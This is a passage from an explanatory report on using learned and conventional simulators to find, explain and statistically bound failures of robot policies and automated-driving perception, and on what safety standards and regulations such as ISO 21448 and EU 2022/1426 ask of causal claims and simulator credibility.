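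The generated videos also suggested that many of the policy's failures with unfamiliar objects happen because it reaches for the wrong object. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it reached for a banana. To confirm this explanation, a tester would have to count how often the real robot makes the same mistake. The team did reproduce some unsafe behaviour with real props. When told to grab a block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it closed it with scissors still inside.

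In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) generated 4,186 runs of 30 seconds for eight robot policies, starting from the first camera images of real trials in RoboArena, a public ranking of robot policies. The policies' average scores correlated with the real leaderboard at 0.989. The rank correlation was 0.970, about what swapping two neighbouring policies in the ranking would produce.

A vision-language model scored each run from 0 to 5 by how far the robot got with its task. A policy could therefore get credit for picking up the right object even if the object then vanished because of a simulator error. With pass-or-fail scoring, the rank correlation fell to 0.922, which means only a few more swaps in the ranking of eight policies.

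This is strong evidence about ranking. It does not show whether the rates are accurate, because a correlation stays the same if every score is too low by the same amount. The study also did not test causes. Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a disaster site. The new scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard. But they did not test any robots in the real versions of these places, and a simulator that ignored the new surroundings would also reproduce the ordinary ranking.

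### Do learned simulators reproduce the way robots fail?

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared seven learned video simulators with two conventional simulators and a real humanoid robot. They labelled each failed run by type (a wrong plan, or a right plan carried out badly) and by the stage where it went wrong, such as grasping or placing.

They also tested failure boundaries, though only against the conventional simulators:

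1. Change the position, orientation or size of an object in small steps, and run the policy ten times at each step in the conventional simulator.
2. Keep neighbouring steps at which the success rates differ by at least 30 percentage points.
3. Measure the success rates at these steps again with new random seeds, so that a lucky first result does not count.
4. Run the same policy ten times at each of these steps in the video simulator, and compare the change in success.

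The table below shows the results for RoboTwin, one of the conventional simulators. The last column compares two sets of RoboTwin runs to show how much the results differ by chance alone.

| Comparison | Best video simulator | Conventional simulator, run again |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates across policies | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Correlation of failure rates at each stage | 0.10 | 0.90 |
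| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 15.9 points | 6.1 points |
| Correct direction of change: position | 69% | 100% |
| Correct direction of change: orientation | 59% | 95% |
| Correct direction of change: size | 76% | 100% |

No video simulator was best on every measure. The one with the highest correlation for success rates had a correlation of only 0.05 for stages. In a task where a robot arranges blocks, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66 per cent of the conventional runs and while placing it in 16 per cent. In one of the video simulators, the figures were 6 and 46 per cent. An engineer who relied on that simulator would try to improve placing, even though the policy failed more often at grasping in the conventional runs.

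The 0.60 is far below RoboWorld's 0.989, but the two studies used different simulators and policies. Jeon and colleagues also averaged each policy's scores over many tasks, while Zhang and colleagues compared policies within each task, which is harder.

The boundary results matter most for identifying causes, because only one factor changes between the two steps. In 95.2 per cent of comparisons, the video simulator understated the change in success. In one case, turning a bottle from −60 to −80 degrees cut a policy's success from 100 per cent to 0 in the conventional simulator. Four of the seven video simulators showed a rise, one showed no change and two showed a fall of 20 percentage points. A tester using them for sensitivity analysis could easily dismiss the bottle's angle as unimportant.

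These results measure how well learned simulators match conventional ones, which have their own flaws. The trials on the real humanoid covered types and stages of failure but not boundaries. Zhang and colleagues point out that their labels describe what a robot visibly did, not what went wrong inside the network.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

A simulator with the wrong success rates can still make real trials more informative. If its rates are too low but rise steadily with the real ones, as in the Veo study, a team can test a few policies in both settings, fit a straight line to the results and use it to correct the simulated rates for other policies. This works only if the other policies resemble those used to fit the line.

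Another method corrects the simulator scene by scene. The tester simulates a large number *N* of scenes, then picks a small number *n* of scenes at random and runs them both in simulation and in reality. Let S be 1 if a simulated run fails and 0 if it passes, and let R be the same for a real run. The estimated real failure rate is

(1/*N*) Σ S_j + (1/*n*) Σ (R_i − S_i)

where *j* runs over the large set and *i* over the small one. Suppose 10 per cent of 10,000 simulated scenes fail. Of 100 scenes run both ways, 12 fail in simulation and 21 in reality. The estimate is 0.10 + 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.19. It is lower than the plain real rate of 0.21 because the 100 scenes happened to be slightly harder than average in the simulator.

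Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. If the real scenes are a random sample from the conditions of interest, the estimate is correct on average no matter how poor the simulator is, but a poor simulator makes it less precise.

The number of real trials saved depends on ρ, the correlation between simulated and real results across individual scenes. If the tester has plenty of simulated results and weights them optimally, the number of real trials needed for a given precision falls to 1 − ρ² of the original. A correlation of 0.9 saves 81 per cent of the real trials, and one of 0.5 saves 25 per cent. The 85 per cent agreement in 3DB's evenly split scenes corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, which would save about half. Simulators as weakly related as SimFusion's two pairs would save almost none. RoboWorld's figure of 0.989 cannot be used in this formula because it describes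 whole policies, not individual scenes.

The method also works for causal effects if each trial tests the same subject under both conditions. For the driver monitor, a team could photograph 50 drivers under a low lamp and a high lamp, then simulate the same 50 faces under both lamps. Suppose the high lamp raises the failure rate by 20 percentage points across thousands of simulated faces, by 18 points for the simulated copies of the 50 drivers, and by 12 points for the drivers themselves. The estimated real effect is 20 + 12 − 18 = 14 points. With 50 drivers, the margin of error would be several points, but the result would be direct evidence that the lamp causes failures outside the simulator.

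Rare failures are much harder to check in real trials. If a system fails once in 10,000 real runs, 100 trials will almost certainly contain no failure, and can show only that the rate is below about 3 per cent. A team can use importance sampling to run more of its real trials where the simulator predicts failures, but it still needs some trials in ordinary conditions to catch failures that the simulator cannot reproduce.

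## What safety standards ask of a causal claim

In many countries, a manufacturer that has found and explained a failure region must convince an assessor that the car is safe enough to sell. The assessment follows industry standards, which describe how to do the safety work, and regulations, which are law.

### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

The older standard for cars, ISO 26262, covers hazards from faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. It takes the car's specified behaviour as given. Werling and colleagues, who described the safety work behind BMW's traffic-jam system, give the example of potholes. If the specification doesn't require the car to slow down on bad roads, driving fast over a pothole doesn't count as a malfunction under ISO 26262.

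ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards from a system in which nothing is broken, such as a network that misreads faces under a high lamp. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, go through it clause by clause. In outline, the manufacturer has to:

1. Specify the system and identify hazardous behaviours. It can set a behaviour aside if people can generally control the result or if no harm follows.
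2. Set an acceptance criterion for the residual risk, which is the risk left after all safety measures.
3. Search for weaknesses in the design and for the triggering conditions that expose them.
4. Change the system or restrict its use if necessary, then start again.
5. Test the scenarios already known to be potentially hazardous, and look for unknown ones, for example with long fleet tests.
6. Argue from the results that the residual risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring the system after release.

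A failure rule such as "head turn above 0.8 and lamp angle above 0.5" is a candidate for step 3. By definition, a triggering condition sets off the hazardous behaviour, so a bright background that merely accompanies the driver monitor's failures would not qualify.

The acceptance criterion, by contrast, can be a plain rate. The standard's worked example is an automatic emergency brake that sometimes brakes for no reason, which could cause a rear-end collision. Such braking must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If *A* is the highest acceptable rate per kilometre and 1 − α the required confidence, the car must cover a distance of

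τ = −ln(α) / *A*

without braking wrongly even once. If human drivers had one rear-end collision every 5 million kilometres, 95 per cent confidence would take about 15 million kilometres. The standard's example uses a confidence of only 67 per cent, which would take 5.5 million. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the standard sets no minimum confidence. They also warn against extending a test that has gone badly, because every extension gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck.

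This formula does not depend on what causes failures. A car could pass with a weakness that nobody has identified, and explaining every known weakness would not exempt a car from driving the required distance.

### Errors of machine-learned components

Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to fix every error they find, which doesn't work for a perception network. Werling and colleagues consider a hypothetical requirement that a network detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within 1 metre. Enough testing will always find a violation of this requirement, however good the network is.

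ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the two standards to machine learning and moves the emphasis from the code to the training data and the tools. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the network, such as a maximum error rate. They argue that ISO 21448 is vague about how to make this translation for cars that drive without constant supervision, and that it merely mentions sensitivity analysis and simulation with random inputs, both of which they consider essential. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on a safety case, which is a structured set of claims with arguments and evidence for each.

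A network can meet an error-rate target without anyone knowing why the remaining errors occur. Whether the manufacturer needs a causal explanation therefore depends on what it claims in its safety case.

### Rules on simulator credibility

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It covers hazards that arise without any fault, including missed detections and disturbances from fog, rain, sunlight and shadows. The manufacturer must show that the system doesn't increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Because the requirement applies to each scenario, good performance elsewhere cannot offset a failure region such as a weakness at dusk.

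Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence, but not in place of the physical tests that the regulation prescribes. They also have to justify the simulator itself:

- **What they validate:** every tool in the chain and its relevant models, such as those for weather, cameras, lidar, steering and brakes. They can validate these separately or together.
- **Against what data:** measurements from the real world, with a record of where the data came from, how good they are and how the team used them to tune the models.
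- **Who checks:** the manufacturer does the validation and documents it in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority assesses the documents and may carry out physical tests of its own.

The regulation lets the manufacturer choose the measures and thresholds for agreement between simulation and reality, but the manufacturer must justify them for the purpose of the test. It must also estimate the uncertainty of the simulated results and add safety margins where necessary. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking and left these credibility rules unchanged.

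In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted worldwide rules for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the main text as UN Regulation No. 185. It is not yet in force, but a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027. The forum also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries with other approval systems, including the United States. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, published before the vote, each signatory should start to bring some or all of that regulation into national law after adoption, or explain in writing why it can't.

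The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe both texts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that an approval authority reviews the safety case under the UN Regulation, while a designated assessor can do so under the GTR. Simulation again needs its own justification. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, notes that authorities could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a late proposed amendment that would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

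The US Food and Drug Administration takes a similar approach to medical devices. Its 2023 guidance on computer models ties the amount of evidence needed to how much a decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The EU regulation uses nearly the same two criteria to decide which driving simulators need a full credibility assessment. In both cases, the evidence is about whether the model's output is accurate enough for its intended use.

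### No standard of proof for a cause

These documents contain confidence levels for failure rates and thresholds for how closely a simulation must match reality, but none appears to set a standard of proof for the claim that a particular condition causes a failure.

Under the EU regulation, the approval authority spot-checks that the safety argument is "understandable and logical" and that the test plans are robust. The manufacturer may base its hazard analysis on a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to combinations of possible causes. Engineers usually draw such a tree from experience. If they wrote that a low sun causes missed pedestrians, and supported this with a plot of failures against the time of day, the regulation would not oblige them to rerun the scenes with a higher sun, though an assessor could still ask them to.

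Some of the credibility rules would make such a rerun easier. For example, a simulator with random elements must be able to repeat a run exactly, which several of the flaky driving simulators described earlier could not guarantee.

The regulation also requires sensitivity analysis, so that the manufacturer can find the parameters that most affect the simulator's output and calibrate them with particular care. This analysis might show that the simulated camera image depends strongly on fog density, but it would not show that fog causes the driving system's failures, either in simulation or on real roads.

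### The case for causal models

Some safety researchers want manufacturers to write their causal assumptions down as a formal model. In *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues apply this to slippery roads. They start from an association between low tyre grip and critical situations, and draw a causal graph of what reduces grip and what follows from it. Grip counts as low when the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.4 or less. They measure how critical a situation is by how much of the car's available braking or steering it demands. The graph should then help answer four questions:

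1. Do the causes in the graph, such as rain and temperature, explain when grip is low?
2. Does low grip explain the critical situations well enough?
3. How large is its causal effect on them?
4. How much would a proposed safety measure reduce that effect, or make low grip rarer?

If the causal effect turns out to be small, the original association was probably misleading and the analysis stops. Otherwise, the engineers look for a cause they can control. They can't change the weather, but they can forbid the car to drive when rainfall is at least 10 mm per hour and the temperature is 0 °C or lower. To check a limit on temperature alone, they would compare

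P(μ ≤ 0.4) with P(μ ≤ 0.4 | do(temperature > 0 °C))

The second probability is the one that would hold if the car drove only above freezing and nothing else changed.

Koopmann and colleagues contrast this with a general rule to stay at least 5 metres from everyone else. This rule also makes critical situations rarer on average, but it doesn't help a car that skids on an empty icy road, and it makes the car keep a needless distance from parked vehicles. It could not serve in a safety case as a measure against low grip.

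The best argument for including causes in a safety case is that they connect a measure to the danger it is supposed to reduce. But a measure based on an incomplete causal graph can miss some of that danger. For example, a ban on driving in freezing rain would still allow the car onto a road that got wet in the afternoon and froze after the rain stopped. The graph would need a variable for water already on the road to reveal that gap.

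*CausalOps* (2023) describes how a company could build and maintain such models alongside its existing safety work, and proposes using them to identify triggering conditions for ISO 21448. In *Causality and Functional Safety*, Maier and colleagues relate causal models to ISO 26262, UL 4600 and the earlier version of ISO 21448. They observe that safety researchers often use Bayesian networks (diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another) and claim that their arrows represent causes, without formally explaining what this implies. The omission matters because recorded data often fit an arrow equally well in either direction, but the two directions predict different results when an engineer intervenes.

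### Is a bounded failure rate enough?

The opposing view is that an assessor should care how often a system causes harm, not why. A causal explanation can be wrong or incomplete, while failures that nobody has thought of still count in a long test drive. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the main proposals for reducing test driving. They found gaps or other serious shortcomings in all of them, and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

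A manufacturer that builds a car first and then measures its failure rate on the road would need a large fleet and many years to drive far enough. Werling and colleagues call this the "approval trap". The result would also apply only to the version tested, and Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can alter its behaviour significantly.

Knowing how a system is built can reduce the driving enormously. Werling and colleagues imagine a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar that brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. After allowing for the small sample, the estimated probabilities of a miss are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

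*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 0.000011

Testing the whole car without looking inside it would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same estimate.

The hundredfold saving depends on the causal assumption that no condition disables two sensors at once. If heavy spray disables two sensors in one encounter in 10,000, the true failure probability is about ten times the estimate, and there is a 90 per cent chance that the 1,000 encounters include no such case. Werling and colleagues assume independence only in a first analysis, and their framework includes a separate analysis of sensors that fail together.

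A manufacturer doesn't need to know what causes failures if it measures the finished car's failure rate directly in representative driving. If it relies on fewer tests, or on tests of parts of the car, it replaces some of the missing data with assumptions about causes, and it should have to defend those assumptions.

### Splitting the risk into trigger and response

One of the proposals that Betschinske and colleagues reviewed is to split the rate of hazardous behaviour in two:

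rate of failure = rate of trigger × P(failure | trigger)

An annex to ISO 21448 applies this to collisions with objects that a car detects too late or not at all. Such a failure requires an object, so a team can count objects in ordinary traffic and separately measure the share of missed detections, using the most efficient method for each. If each estimate is an upper bound with 97.5 per cent confidence, their product is an upper bound with at least 95 per cent confidence.

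The formula is exact only if every failure involves the trigger. For the driver monitor under uniform draws, using a lamp angle above 0.5 as the trigger gives the correct value, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Using a brightness above 0.5 gives only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, because it leaves out the half of the failures that have a dark background.

The two numbers must also describe the same conditions, or the result can be wrong even if both are accurate. Suppose a team measures in real cars that the lamp is high half the time, and takes the failure probability of 0.2 from a simulator that draws head turn independently. Suppose also that real drivers make all their large head turns under high lamps, perhaps because they look around most in car parks lit from above. If large head turns take up 20 per cent of driving time, as in the simulator, they take up 40 per cent of the time under high lamps. The true failure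 rate is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, twice the team's figure of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

Reusing old data creates a similar problem. For the emergency brake, a team can split the rate of wrongful braking into the rate of false collision predictions and the probability that such a prediction leads to braking. False predictions are more common than wrongful braking, so their rate is quicker to measure. To estimate the probability, the team might run the new software on recordings from older cars. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the team would then have to show that the false predictions in those recordings resemble the new car's, and they know of no established way to correct for a difference. A car that drives itself can also change how often it meets a trigger. If it leaves large gaps, for instance, more drivers may cut in.

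The trigger in the formula doesn't have to be a cause of failure to give a correct estimate of the current risk. When the scene script copies the lamp angle into the background brightness, using a brightness above 0.5 as the trigger gives the correct answer of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. But an engineer who took brightness to be the cause would expect a darker background to prevent every failure, and it would prevent none.

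### A worked safety argument

Suppose the driver monitor is going into a real car. The hazardous behaviour is a missed warning, in which the driver looks away and the network reports that they are watching the road. The manufacturer allows at most one missed warning per 1,000 hours of driving. Its engineers believe the failure rule is right and want to fit a shade that blocks light from lamp angles above 0.5. Their safety case could run as follows.

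| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The network fails in the region that the rule describes | A fresh sample inside the rule and another outside it |
| Head turn and lamp angle both cause the failures in the simulator | Samples with each clause removed in turn, all parameters drawn independently |
| The network is at fault | People, or another network, can tell from the same images where the driver is looking, and the simulator's labels are correct |
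| The lamp has the same effect in a real car | Photographs of the same drivers under low and high lamps, with large and small head turns |
| The trigger occurs this often | Recordings from real cars that give head turn and lamp angle *together* |
| The shade prevents these failures | Failing conditions repeated in a real car with the shade fitted |
| Few other failures remain | Representative driving with the finished system |
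| The argument stays valid | Monitoring after release, and a new analysis when the network, the cabin or the use of the car changes |

Suppose the recordings show one large head turn per hour, with a high lamp present in 5 per cent of those turns. If the network fails every time the two occur together, it misses 50 warnings per 1,000 hours, far above the limit. To meet the limit, the shade would have to prevent at least 98 per cent of these misses, even if the network never failed in any other way. If the team repeats 299 randomly chosen failing conditions with the shade fitted and the network gets all of them right, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that the network would still fail in no more than 1 per cent of such conditions. This trigger would then cause at most 0.5 missed warnings per 1,000 hours, provided the estimate of how often it occurs is accurate.

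The total also includes failures that the rule doesn't describe. To show with 95 per cent confidence that all missed warnings together stay within the limit, the team needs about 3,000 hours of representative driving with no missed warnings. It also needs an independent way to tell where the drivers were looking, or missed warnings would go unnoticed.

An assessor interested only in the failure rate could accept those 3,000 hours and ignore the rest of the table. The causal evidence justifies fitting a shade rather than, for example, darkening the background. It would also help if the manufacturer later wanted to use the monitor in a delivery van whose drivers turn their heads five times as often. The 3,000 hours in the car would be weak evidence about the van, but the engineers could predict that, if the light reached the driver in the same way, failures from the known trigger would rise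 about fivefold, to at most 2.5 per 1,000 hours. That upper bound exceeds the limit, so the van would need a better shade or network before any test drive began.
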